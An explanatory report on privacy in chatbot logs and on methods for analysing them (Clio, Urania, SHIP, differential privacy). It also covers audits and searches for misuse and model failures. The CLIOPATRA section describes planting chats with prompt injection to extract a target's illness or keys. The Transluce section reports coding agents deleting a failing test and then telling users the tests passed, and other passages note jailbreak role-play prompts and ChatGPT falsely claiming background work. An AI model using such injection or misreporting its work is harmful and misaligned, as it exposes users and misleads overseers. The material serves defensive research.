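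Employers usually decide how their employees' work conversations are used. An employer that provides a Claude for Work account is the data controller, and an archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* refers employees to the employer's own policies. If a clerk at the travel agency uses the company's account to draft a complaint about her manager, the agency controls the record. Asking for her consent wouldn't help much, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse an employer. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic may also link a personal account to an organisation's enterprise account if the user signed up with a work email address.

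Under the GDPR, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from age 16, though countries can lower this to 13. Below that age, a parent has to agree. The GDPR also gives children's interests particular weight in the balancing test. But logs rarely show a user's age, and a twelve-year-old who claims to be an adult will be recorded as one.

Anthropic now sometimes asks users to confirm their age or identity, which can involve an identity document or a face scan. The more people a company checks this way, the more sensitive data it collects about adults to find the children. Age checks also don't protect a child whose parent or teacher describes them to a chatbot.

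### What users expect and what happens

Nezhad and colleagues watched ten computer science students use a simulated ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. The material contained names, addresses and social security numbers, and the researchers didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy. Eight students showed no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of the sensitive details. One left out a few details at first and then stopped bothering, and another barely used the chatbot. None of the ten looked for the privacy settings.

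In a second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain personal details. It offered to remove or disguise them and linked to the training and memory settings. Eight students explored those settings, and five used at least one. Four opted out of training and five left it on, including one who had meant to opt out until they read ChatGPT's description of the setting.

The study was small and used data belonging to invented people. Everyone had the panel in the second session, so practice may explain part of the change. Still, computer science students probably know more about such settings than most people. If none of them looked for the settings unprompted, a company can't infer much from a user leaving the default alone. One student also said they would be more cautious with their own contact details than with someone else's, and added that this was "not good".

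Many users also don't realise that people may read their chats. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies to real users, and that the contractors sometimes see whole conversations. Part of the work is safety-related, as they also train ChatGPT to flatter people less. Someone who works with the prompts was asked whether users know about this and replied, "I don't think they would imagine some contractor somewhere" was analysing them.

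The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first uses a filter to remove personal information. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI warns in its documentation that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers. Contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. They might need the summary to judge a personalised reply, but showing it to them is hard to reconcile with data minimisation if they are only checking whether ChatGPT got a fact right.

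Other companies also have people read conversations. Anthropic told reporters that it does this for users who have the training setting on, after removing account identifiers. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. Contractors at Meta reported seeing phone numbers, email addresses and selfies (Shibu, 2025, *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*).

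When Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their conversations, the company didn't answer, and after publication it pointed to a help page. Under the Banco Popular ruling, OpenAI can't escape the duty to inform users by hiding their usernames from its contractors. Constantin argues that the ruling settled "the part that matters", but the court didn't consider how prominent the information has to be or whether a help page is enough.

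Chats also reach companies that neither run nor oversee the model. Many chatbot websites contain trackers, small programs from advertising and analytics firms that report what visitors do. To measure what these trackers receive, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and searched the outgoing traffic for the prompt, the chat's web address and the user's identity. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested more sites over longer sessions, because some leaks happen only after a site has given the chat a title.

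| | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 20 popular chatbots | 25 general chatbots and 17 for health, law or education |
| Test | One prompt, repeated in private mode on the seven sites that offer it | Two prompts in separate chats, with moves between them |
| Sent conversation text | 3 sent prompts and parts of replies to Microsoft Clarity, which records what appears on the page | 9 sent the exact prompt to trackers |
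| Sent other traces of the chat | 15 sent its web address or identifier | 21 sent its title |
| Sent anything to a third party | 17 | Not the main measure |

Most of this seems to result from careless design. A tracker on a news site records the page title, which shows which article somebody opened. A chatbot often generates the page title from the user's question, so the same tracker receives a summary of the conversation.

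The data are often easy to connect to a person. Of the 13 general chatbots that leaked titles or prompts in the study by Bekos and colleagues, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and eight sent the email address and the titles or prompts to the same company. The legal assistant AI Lawyer sent the title and the email address to Meta and ByteDance in the same request. Health chatbots passed on a test prompt about anxiety and trouble sleeping.

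Both studies used test accounts, and they show which sites leak but not how many people are affected. Bekos and colleagues tested from the eastern United States and accepted every cookie request, so a European who refuses cookies might fare better. They also found in a follow-up experiment that ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers. Private modes helped considerably, and Jazlan and colleagues found no private session that sent chat content or the user's identity to third parties.

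Reading the privacy policy would not always have warned users. All 20 policies that Jazlan and colleagues read disclose some data collection for purposes such as analytics or advertising, but eight don't name the third parties they observed. The policies of the three sites that sent conversation text to Microsoft Clarity list other recipients but not Clarity. Claude's policy was among the better ones, listing many of the third parties on its site and the types of data they receive.

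A company whose website leaks chat titles to advertisers has a weaker argument for using legitimate interests as its lawful basis for safety analysis, because the balancing test takes safeguards into account.

### Whether safety analysis needs its own consent

The best argument for not requiring consent is that the people who most need watching would refuse. Scammers will opt out of scam detection if they can. Failures can also come to light long after the event. Anthropic's search of its contractors' old transcripts could have missed an attacker if it had covered only people who had agreed. Ordinary users benefit too, since the next customer may get the right flight because somebody studied Dana's conversation. Opt-in samples are also distorted, as a later section explains.

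Asking users for consent may not give them much control. If people click through pop-ups and never open the settings, a consent screen mostly protects the company. Strict limits on which logs the company may keep, who may read them and what those readers may do with them would probably protect Dana better than another consent request.

Privacy advocates reply that a use can be beneficial and still not be one people expect. Privacy International makes this argument about training data, saying that nobody who posted online before 2022 would have expected a company to build a language model from their posts. The same reasoning applies to chats. A patient who expects a pharmacist to check a prescription for dangerous combinations doesn't expect a contractor to read the pharmacist's notes and rate how politely the pharmacist spoke, even if the ratings would improve the service. A company could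 also use the potential benefit to justify reading every transcript, because any of them might contain a failure that nobody has found yet.

Users' expectations aren't a perfect guide either. If companies read chats for long enough, people will come to expect it, and the practice will then seem justified. The balancing test therefore also has to consider how sensitive the data are and what could happen to the person, which in some cases includes being reported to the police.

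Whether users must consent should depend on the kind of analysis. Automated scanning for serious misuse doesn't need consent. It can't work if attackers can refuse it, and most people probably expect an online service to do it.

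## Summarising conversations without reading them

An analyst can learn what people ask a chatbot about without knowing who asked. She may not even need to read the chats, if a language model can read them for her and report only what many of them have in common. Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this. The system has since been renamed Anthropic Insights, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, but most papers on it still use the old name.

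*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains why the company wanted a way to summarise conversations without staff reading them. People send millions of messages a day, far more than staff could read. Many contain private details, and some would distress reviewers.

### One medical chat in Clio

Suppose Dana's mother, Ruth, comes home after her operation and opens a personal Claude account. She writes that she is 71, has lupus and had a hip replaced at St Brendan's last Thursday. Since yesterday her calf has been swollen and she has been short of breath. She asks whether to phone her surgeon, Dr Hale, or wait until Monday. Clio would process this chat in five steps.

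1. A program records simple attributes, or *facets*, such as the number of messages. A small, cheap model then answers questions about the chat, including what the user wanted. Its instructions limit it to two sentences and forbid names, places and other identifying details. For Ruth, it might write that the user has lupus and wants advice on a swollen calf and breathlessness after hip surgery. Dr Hale and St Brendan's are gone, but the illness is still there because it matters to the request.
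2. Another model converts this sentence into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called *k-means* then sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It picks k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle. Ruth's chat ends up among others about recovering from joint surgery.
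3. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. If only six people had asked about joint surgery, the analyst would never see that cluster.
4. A larger model reads 50 of the sentences from the cluster, chosen at random, and 50 from just outside it for contrast. It writes a name of up to ten words and a two-sentence description, which together make up the *cluster summary*. The name of Ruth's cluster might be "Advise on symptoms after joint replacement".
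5. A model rates the privacy of each cluster summary from 1 to 5. A 1 means that the text could identify a person, a 3 that it might narrow the search to a few thousand people, and a 5 that it identifies nobody. Clio removes clusters rated 1 or 2.

The analyst sees the cluster summaries and the number of conversations in each cluster. Clio also groups the clusters into broader topics, so she can start with health advice and narrow down to joint surgery. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. They don't publish k, because knowing it would help abusers work out how much coordinated traffic they could send before it formed its own cluster.

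Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users that the company's employees get no access to raw conversations when they use Clio for research. A model processes everything Ruth wrote, including the health details, so the GDPR's restrictions on special categories of data still matter.

### How accurate the clusters are

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. They ran Clio on the chats, gave it the list of topics, and had it assign each cluster to one. Clio put 94 per cent of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing, and did almost equally well in every language. Accuracy fell to 84 per cent on a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful topics, which matter most for oversight. The team thinks this is partly because Claude was evasive about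 such material, which also made the invented chats worse.

Giving Clio the topics made the test easier. When Clio generated its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many geopolitics questions into a cluster about explaining complex topics and fixing technology.

Staff also compared 200 real conversations with the model's summaries and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. Most errors involved long chats with several requests, where the model left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones.

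Those accuracy figures apply only to questions about a chat's topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers not to cite them for questions about how Claude behaved or how a user felt. If an analyst asks what went wrong in each chat and gives the model no way to answer "nothing", the model will report a fault in every one. The instructions for naming clusters also make names that describe harm slightly more likely, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice".

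Cluster size is also a poor measure of prevalence. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each chat goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10 per cent of Claude.ai chats cover several topics. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using clusters to learn what those categories contain.

### How private the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues tested privacy on 5,000 real conversations, using a model to rate the text at three stages. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5 per cent of the small model's summaries. None of the cluster summaries scored 3 or below. In an earlier test, the rating model correctly classified 98 per cent of 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

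However, the rating model rates each text separately on whether it would identify somebody. It might reasonably give a high score to a summary that mentioned a woman in her seventies with lupus and a new hip, but a neighbour who knew about Ruth's operation could learn from that summary that she has lupus.

### Planting chats to expose someone else's

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what a determined version of that neighbour could do. Their attacker sends the chatbot several messages that resemble the target's chat, hoping Clio will put them in the same cluster as that chat. If it does, the cluster can pass the minimum size even though the target is the only real patient in it. The planted messages also contain text designed to make the summarising model repeat the target's details, a technique called *prompt injection*.

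The attacker already knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and has a list of her possible illnesses. He also knows which models Clio uses and the minimum cluster size. He can open a few accounts and read the cluster summaries once they are public.

The researchers attacked a local copy they had built of Anthropic's system, not the live one. They mixed 100 invented medical chats with 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and tried to extract the illness mentioned in each invented chat.

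The most successful attack extracted the illness of 65 per cent of the targets when Clio ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models for which Anthropic hadn't designed its prompts. The attacker could decline to answer when unsure, and when he named an illness he was right about 98 per cent of the time. With Claude models, he extracted the illness of 17 per cent of the targets, all correctly. Someone who guessed every target's illness from age, gender and one symptom, without seeing any cluster summaries, would be right 22 per cent of the time. Clio's output helped the attacker mainly by letting him be certain about some of the targets.

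The attack works less well in larger datasets, because the planted chats are less likely to join the target's cluster. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker extracted 26 per cent of the illnesses when the dataset had 1,000 other chats, 8 per cent with 10,000 and 2 per cent with 100,000. The attacker's answers were still always correct, but 2 per cent is only about two of the 100 targets. Anthropic's published analysis of general usage covered a million conversations, so the rate there could be lower still. Annamalai and colleagues argue that privacy has to hold for every user, and that even a few leaks are a serious breach when the attacker can be certain of them.

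Clio's privacy rating flagged none of the 163 cluster summaries from which the researchers had extracted an illness, and it gave more than half of them the top score of 5. The rating model's explanations were that the summaries contained no names and that the symptoms were common, which was true of each detail separately.

The same approach worked outside medicine. In invented programming chats, the attacker recovered 56 of 100 secret access keys. Those chats were easy targets because each one told the assistant to reproduce the key exactly.

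### The Imperial College audit

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of Claude usage, and had the resulting clusters audited before publishing them. Auditors from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify users or otherwise violate Anthropic's *threat model*, a document that sets out who might attack, what they can do and what counts as success.

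Anthropic's threat model covers four harms: linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude, learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, exposing a small group, and exposing an organisation's private plans. It assumes the attacker is a competent outsider who has every published cluster, knows how Clio works and can use public records, social media and the best AI models. The auditors received $1,000 in Claude credits and an offer of more.

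They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster summary contained phrases distinctive of that software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a violation, since it exposed no person, small group or organisation, but plans to raise minimum cluster sizes substantially.

This is fairly good evidence that a reader of those clusters can't work out who is in them, though the account comes from Anthropic and covers one team's work over two weeks. Anthropic's staff had also reviewed every cluster summary before sharing it, so the audit tested Clio together with human review and is weaker evidence about Clio alone.

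The audit and the attack study are compatible because they assume different adversaries, and a system can withstand one and still fail against the other. The Imperial team could read Clio's output but could not add to its input. The attacker in *CLIOPATRA* writes some of the chats that Clio analyses.

Anthropic judged that an attacker could plant conversations, but that doing so would be far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the dates of the sampled chats only after a study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to be picked in the random sample, form a tight enough cluster, and get past automated and human review.

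Sampling is a serious obstacle for the attacker. Suppose a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, which is about the size of each study in the pilot. Each conversation then has a 1 in 400 chance of being selected. To get 50 planted chats into the sample, he would need to send about 20,000. Ruth's own chat would still have only a 1 in 400 chance, and if it isn't selected, he learns nothing.

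Annamalai and colleagues answer that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. As more outsiders gain access, a researcher or a researcher's acquaintance may know a study's design in advance and have a reason to plant chats. They add that Clio's protection then depends mainly on how hard it is to send huge numbers of conversations, and malicious actors reportedly do this routinely. They think an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than the one who seems most practical today.

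They are right about what the audit should have tested, although Anthropic's argument is persuasive when the attacker is a stranger. Anthropic first tries each study on WildChat, which could reveal a researcher's malicious question but not malicious chats planted in Claude's own traffic. A better test would let auditors plant chats in a private copy containing 250,000 conversations, with the usual human review in place.

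The researchers reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and described plans for better filtering and tighter access.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Annamalai and colleagues doubt that better filters will be enough, because there is a limit to how reliably any filter removes personal details. Differential privacy relies on random noise of a known size instead. To define it, take two logs, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. Let M be the procedure that turns a log into a publication. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible publications,

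Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. This is the earlier limit of e^ε, now applied to one conversation and with a small allowance δ, such as one in 100,000. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

For example, the travel agency's count of customers who mentioned surgery is 112 if it includes Dana and 111 if it doesn't. Before publishing the count, the agency adds a random whole number, which may be negative. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, this number has a 24.5 per cent chance of being zero. Each step away from zero, in either direction, divides the probability by e^0.5 (about 1.65).

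| Published count | Probability if Dana mentioned surgery | Probability if she didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 9.0% | 14.9% |
| 111 | 14.9% | 24.5% |
| 112 | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| 113 | 14.9% | 9.0% |

In every row, the larger probability is about 1.65 times the smaller. Suppose an attacker knows about the other 111 customers and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Dana mentioned surgery. If the agency publishes 113, he should raise his estimate to 62 per cent, which is the highest it could go whatever number the agency published.

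The published count will be within five of the true count about 94 per cent of the time. An error of up to five hardly matters for a count of 112, but it would make a count of 3 useless.

Privacy losses add up. If the agency publishes twelve different counts from the same log, each with ε = 0.5, the total ε is 6, and e^6 is about 400. But further use of a noisy result doesn't weaken the guarantee unless someone goes back to the log, so a language model can write a description from noisy counts without further loss of privacy.

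### How Urania applies it

In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google use this last property to build a differentially private counterpart to Clio. Like Clio, Urania begins by summarising each chat and computing an embedding, but its later steps differ.

1. A private version of k-means uses noise to limit how far any one chat can move the cluster centres. It outputs the centres but not the list of chats in each cluster. Urania then assigns each chat to its nearest centre internally.
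2. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold.
3. For a random sample of chats in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Ruth's might be "surgery", "pain" and "medical advice". It can't pick "lupus" unless the word is on the list.
4. Urania counts how many of the sampled chats have each keyword. This set of counts is a *histogram*. It adds noise to every count and keeps the keywords with the highest results.
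5. A model writes the cluster summary from those keywords alone, without seeing any chats.

The limit of five keywords means Ruth can change at most five counts, each by one, so Urania has to add enough noise to hide all five changes together. If ε for the histogram is 1, each count is off by about five on average. A keyword that appears in 60 chats will probably be kept, while one that appears in four may lose its place to a keyword that nobody used.

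The keyword list itself could reveal private information, since an unusual word might come from a single chat. Urania can build the list from public conversations, or from the private ones by keeping only words whose noisy counts are high enough.

A planted instruction can still influence the keywords a model produces for the planted chat. But the model that writes the cluster summary receives neither the instruction nor Ruth's chat, so it cannot repeat a secret from her chat.

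### What detail is lost

Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on a public set of chats and measured what share of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. Urania found 72 per cent with ε at 10 for clustering and 5 for keywords. With ε at 2 for clustering and 1 for keywords, it found 8 per cent, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The researchers suspect that the decline is largely due to the private clustering, because with more noise it puts many cluster centres where there are few or no chats.

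Some cluster summaries became too vague to use. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries in 62 to 70 per cent of comparisons, but when it scored the two systems separately, both averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. Its preference is therefore weak evidence that the summaries are useful.

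Even the strictest setting offers a fairly weak privacy guarantee. Its total ε is about 5, counting the noisy cluster sizes and the keyword list, so adding one conversation to the data could make some result up to about 150 times more likely.

The protection may be better in practice than the formula implies. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with ε set to 25, at which the formula guarantees almost no privacy. The attacker's confident answers were right between 15 and 51 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100 per cent against Clio. With ε set to 50, they were right 100 per cent of the time for Qwen.

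Urania's guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time. If Ruth discusses her lupus in 30 chats, the limit on what they could reveal together is 30 times ε. Clio at least requires a minimum number of accounts in each cluster, so one talkative user can't form a cluster alone. Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem.

### Google's study of image requests

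Google has since used Urania on a far larger log. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images. The researchers didn't look at the images or individual prompts. Urania sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters on subjects such as product photos, floor plans and chemistry diagrams. The team excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations and asked the same yes-or-no questions about every conversation. They found, for example, that nearly 80 per cent of requests in the social and viral clusters involved people.

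The total ε was at most 0.04, so including or leaving out one conversation could change the probability of any result by only about 4 per cent. Random sampling helps keep ε low, because an outsider doesn't know whether a particular conversation is in the sample. If a study samples one conversation in 100, a procedure with an ε of 1.6 for the sample has an ε of about 0.04 for the full log. A large sample also helps, because the same noise distorts high counts proportionally less.

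Tucker-Ray and colleagues say their privacy rules prevented them from validating the classifications by reading conversations, so they treat the results as indications of direction and rank. They also analysed only text. If someone uploaded two pictures and wrote "make this look like this", Urania had almost no usable information.

That is acceptable in a study of how people make birthday cards, but a regulator measuring how often a model gives dangerous medical advice would need more evidence that the labels were right. People could check the classifier on chats from volunteers, although volunteers may write about different things from other users.

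### Starting from the question with SHIP

Neither Clio nor Urania handles combinations of topics well. A hospital regulator might want to know which symptoms people mention after each type of surgery, and whether they ask about seeing a doctor. Separate clusters about hips, breathlessness and appointments wouldn't show her which of these came up in the same conversation.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts with the analyst's questions. A model works out which attributes the questions require, which here would be the surgery, the symptom and the request. SHIP then builds a list of categories for each attribute, from broad to specific. Some categories come from the chats, if enough chats fit them after SHIP adds noise to the counts. A model suggests others from general knowledge, so that a less common operation such as ankle replacement isn't left out just because the noise hid it.

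SHIP can now turn Ruth's chat into a row in a private table, recording the hip replacement, the breathlessness and the question of whether to call a doctor. It counts single attributes and small combinations of them, adds noise to the counts, and generates a new table of invented rows that roughly match. It publishes this table instead of the private one. The regulator can run as many queries on the invented table as she likes without any further loss of privacy.

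Chen and colleagues compared methods by giving each method's output to an AI agent and asking it factual questions about WildChat. With ε set to 1, the agent answered 63 per cent correctly using SHIP's table, 45 per cent using the best simpler table and 6 per cent using Urania's output. The test suits SHIP, which the team designed for answering questions, better than Urania, which is for exploring. The researchers also point out that their reference answers use the same three-level categories as SHIP.

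SHIP's score fell to 53 per cent when ε rose to 5, although a higher ε weakens privacy and should make the task easier. Differences of ten points may therefore be partly due to chance, but the gap with Urania is much larger.

SHIP did poorly at describing how topics changed over long conversations. Most complete sequences of topics were too rare to detect above the noise, even when each topic was common. An overseer studying how a model gradually starts complying with repeated requests would face the same difficulty.

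### Choosing between them

The choice depends mainly on who will see the results, how many people share the pattern and whether the analyst already knows what to look for. The group sizes below are rough guides.

| Who will see the results | What the analyst wants to find | Smallest useful group | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few staff with controlled access | Patterns nobody has thought of | Dozens of accounts | Clio |
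| Selected outside researchers | Patterns nobody has thought of | Hundreds of accounts | Clio with high minimum sizes, random sampling and human review |
| The public | Broad themes in a very large log | Hundreds of chats | Urania |
| The public | How often one known event occurs | Dozens of chats | A single noisy count |
| The public | How several known attributes go together | Hundreds of chats | SHIP |
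| A few authorised staff | One dangerous conversation | One chat | A targeted search |

Public releases should use the strictest method because nobody can withdraw the data later. An attacker may learn something about Ruth next year that makes a harmless cluster summary revealing. A formal guarantee would still hold, provided that ε is small, whereas Clio's ratings depend on what a model classified as identifying when it rated the summary.

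If Clio clustered chats by what the customer asked for, it would be a poor choice for counting the travel agency's 40 false confirmations, because they would be scattered among thousands of ordinary requests to change a flight. The manager already knows what she is looking for, so she can count them from the booking records. If she wants to publish the figure, she can add a little random noise to it, which will protect individual customers and barely change the count.

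None of the aggregate methods can pick out one dangerous chat. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a lone case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Differential privacy is designed to prevent such a discovery, because any result that reliably revealed one bomb-maker's chat could also reveal Ruth's. Anthropic therefore uses a different version of Clio for safety work, in which a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

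## Searching the logs for misuse and model failures

The travel agency's manager can search her logs in two ways. If she knows what she is looking for, such as a false confirmation like the one Dana received, she can define it and check every conversation against the definition. To find problems she hasn't thought of, she can group similar conversations and look for groups that seem unusual. AI developers use both methods to look for scammers and for faults in their own models. They need both because the first misses problems nobody has thought of, and somebody still has to investigate the groups found by the second to learn whether anything is wrong.

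### Writing a definition that a model can apply

The simplest fixed classifier is a rule. The manager could flag every conversation where the airline returned an error and the assistant then used the word "confirmed". This would catch Dana's conversation but miss one where the assistant wrote "you're all set". An *AI judge*, a model that reads a transcript and labels it, can catch both if its instructions are precise.

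*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) explains how Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, wrote such instructions. The team read sessions in which people used coding agents and picked two behaviours to measure. An agent *oversells* when it makes its work sound more complete or more certain than it is. It *evades monitoring* when it weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but then told the user that the tests were converted.

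The team gave Claude Fable a rough description of each behaviour and some annotated transcripts. Claude drafted a rubric with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples, and people then corrected the rubric by hand. For each session, the judge decides whether the behaviour occurred, whether that was hard to judge, and whether the case was severe. To count as severe, the behaviour must be blatant and persistent, show malicious intent, or have serious consequences, such as deploying unreviewed code to a live product.

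In roughly 5,000 sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, the judges found severe monitor evasion in 1.9 per cent and severe overselling in 1.8 per cent. In about 3,600 of Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0 and 0.1 per cent. Different people doing different work produced the two sets, so the gap may reflect how people used the agents as much as how the agents behave. Zhang also warns against using the data to compare models, because each model was used in a different, non-random set of sessions.

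The rubrics cover only two behaviours. If an agent had copied a user's passwords to a public website and reported this honestly, neither judge's rubric would have covered it.

### Clio without its privacy protections

In 2024, Anthropic searched for unexpected misuse with the safety version of Clio, whose results a few authorised staff can trace to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues explain that this version also drops two of the usual protections, the minimum cluster size and the model that removes cluster summaries that could identify somebody.

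There are good reasons for these changes. A minimum cluster size could hide a scam run from three accounts, and Anthropic has to identify abusers to stop them. But the privacy tests and the Imperial College audit don't apply to this version, so users have to rely on Anthropic's access controls. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated employees can read flagged conversations in a secure environment.

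Clustering is most useful when each conversation looks harmless and only the pattern is suspicious. One person who asks for search keywords about garden furniture is probably running a shop, but if hundreds of accounts ask for keywords on the same topic, somebody may be flooding search engines with spam. Clio found a large cluster of this kind. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and Anthropic removed them.

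Clio also found many accounts using the same elaborate prompt to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations used formats that a search for matching text would have missed, but Clio grouped their conversations together because it compares meanings rather than exact words.

Anthropic used the same method in October 2024, when it launched a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. It knew that testers couldn't anticipate every way this might go wrong. Claude picked out conversations in which it had operated a computer, and Clio clustered a large sample of them. Tamkin and colleagues report that the safety team refined its safeguards and acted against some accounts as a result. They don't give an example of a harm the team discovered this way, so it is hard to judge how much the search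 added to the tests before launch.

Before the US elections that year, Claude selected conversations about politics, voting and democratic participation, and staff reviewed the resulting clusters. Many were harmless, such as explanations of how the US political system works. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, including writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit. This is the most uncomfortable of the examples because, to find a few people breaking a rule about campaigning, the company gathered a sample of political conversations in a system that can link them to accounts. The GDPR gives political opinions the same special protection as health data.

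Clio's results are only a starting point for an investigation. Clusters can include people who have done nothing wrong, and Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic does not automatically act against accounts based on clusters alone. A later section covers what should happen before Anthropic acts. The method can also miss someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and sends them to different companies' models, because each company sees only the requests sent to its own models.

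### Checking a classifier against a second score

A developer can use clusters to test the classifiers it already runs. Anthropic took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each one a *concern score* from 1 to 5. It then compared each cluster's average score with the share of conversations in that cluster that its safety classifiers had flagged.

The correlation between the two measures was 0.71, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they had no linear relationship. The measures agreed fairly closely, but the clusters where they disagreed were more useful. The classifiers were probably raising false alarms in clusters with many flagged conversations but a low concern score, and missing something in clusters with few flagged conversations but a high score.

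| | What the comparison revealed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Advice on CVs and job applications | CVs are full of personal details, which also appear when somebody is tracking a victim |
| False alarms | Programming questions related to security or networks | Defenders and attackers ask similar questions |
| False alarms | Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters | The text is full of weapons, attacks and damage |
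| Misses | Translations of sexually explicit text | The request itself is only for a translation |
| Misses | Role-play described as unconstrained, with sensitive themes | The classifiers flagged only 31 per cent of the cluster |

Tamkin and colleagues suggest the explanation for the CVs; the other explanations are guesses. Some of the conversations outside the 31 per cent may have been within the rules, so the classifiers didn't necessarily miss all of them. Even where the classifiers did miss a conversation that broke the rules, Claude may have refused the request.

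The comparison has two weaknesses. It uses averages, so the classifiers and the concern score could both mark a tenth of a cluster as harmful but flag different conversations. The team also treated the concern score as the correct answer. If both methods miss the same kind of abuse, both numbers for that cluster will be low, and nobody will have a reason to look at it.

### Searching for worsening moods

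Clio's safety searches look mainly for misuse by users. OpenAI has tried to find model failures by looking at how users react. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it. For each problem, they described what went wrong and quoted the evidence. Models then grouped the problems into themes.

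Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Worsening mood is therefore a useful place to start looking, but a weak signal by itself. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates. If 1 per cent of other conversations contained a violation, 2 per cent of the worsening ones would, and an analyst who read only those would find no violation in 98 of every 100. If the mood worsened in one conversation in 20, those conversations would also contain only about a tenth of all violations.

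One of the examples shows why the user's reaction can matter. A user asked for an Excel macro, a small program that runs inside a spreadsheet, to delete selected data under certain conditions. The request could have meant clearing cells in particular columns or removing entire rows. ChatGPT didn't ask which the user meant or suggest making a backup, and it wrote code that removed entire rows. The user ran the macro and then told ChatGPT, with surprise and annoyance, that it had deleted all their data.

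Up to that point, the transcript would have looked like a success because the request was clear and the user promptly got working code. An expert reviewer might have noticed the ambiguity, but only the user knew what the spreadsheet contained and what the macro had done to it. Sheahan accepts that the failure would have been hard to detect without the complaint. Other people may have run similar macros and angrily closed the window without complaining, and the search can't count them. A later section discusses these silent users. Dana would have been one of them. She believed her flight was on Wednesday when her chat ended, so she probably didn't sound upset in the transcript.

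In other cases, the user's frustration built up during the conversation. ChatGPT told one user that it was working in the background, which it couldn't do, and gave delivery times. The user waited hours before ChatGPT said it couldn't work that way. Another user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where the epicentre was. ChatGPT named a different earthquake and, when the user questioned this, repeated its answer and said there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area.

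The search found one possible scam partly by luck. A user had asked ChatGPT to polish increasingly desperate messages asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation because it mistakenly attributed the distress in those messages to the user, and then identified the possible scam. The search might have missed a scammer who wrote cheerful messages.

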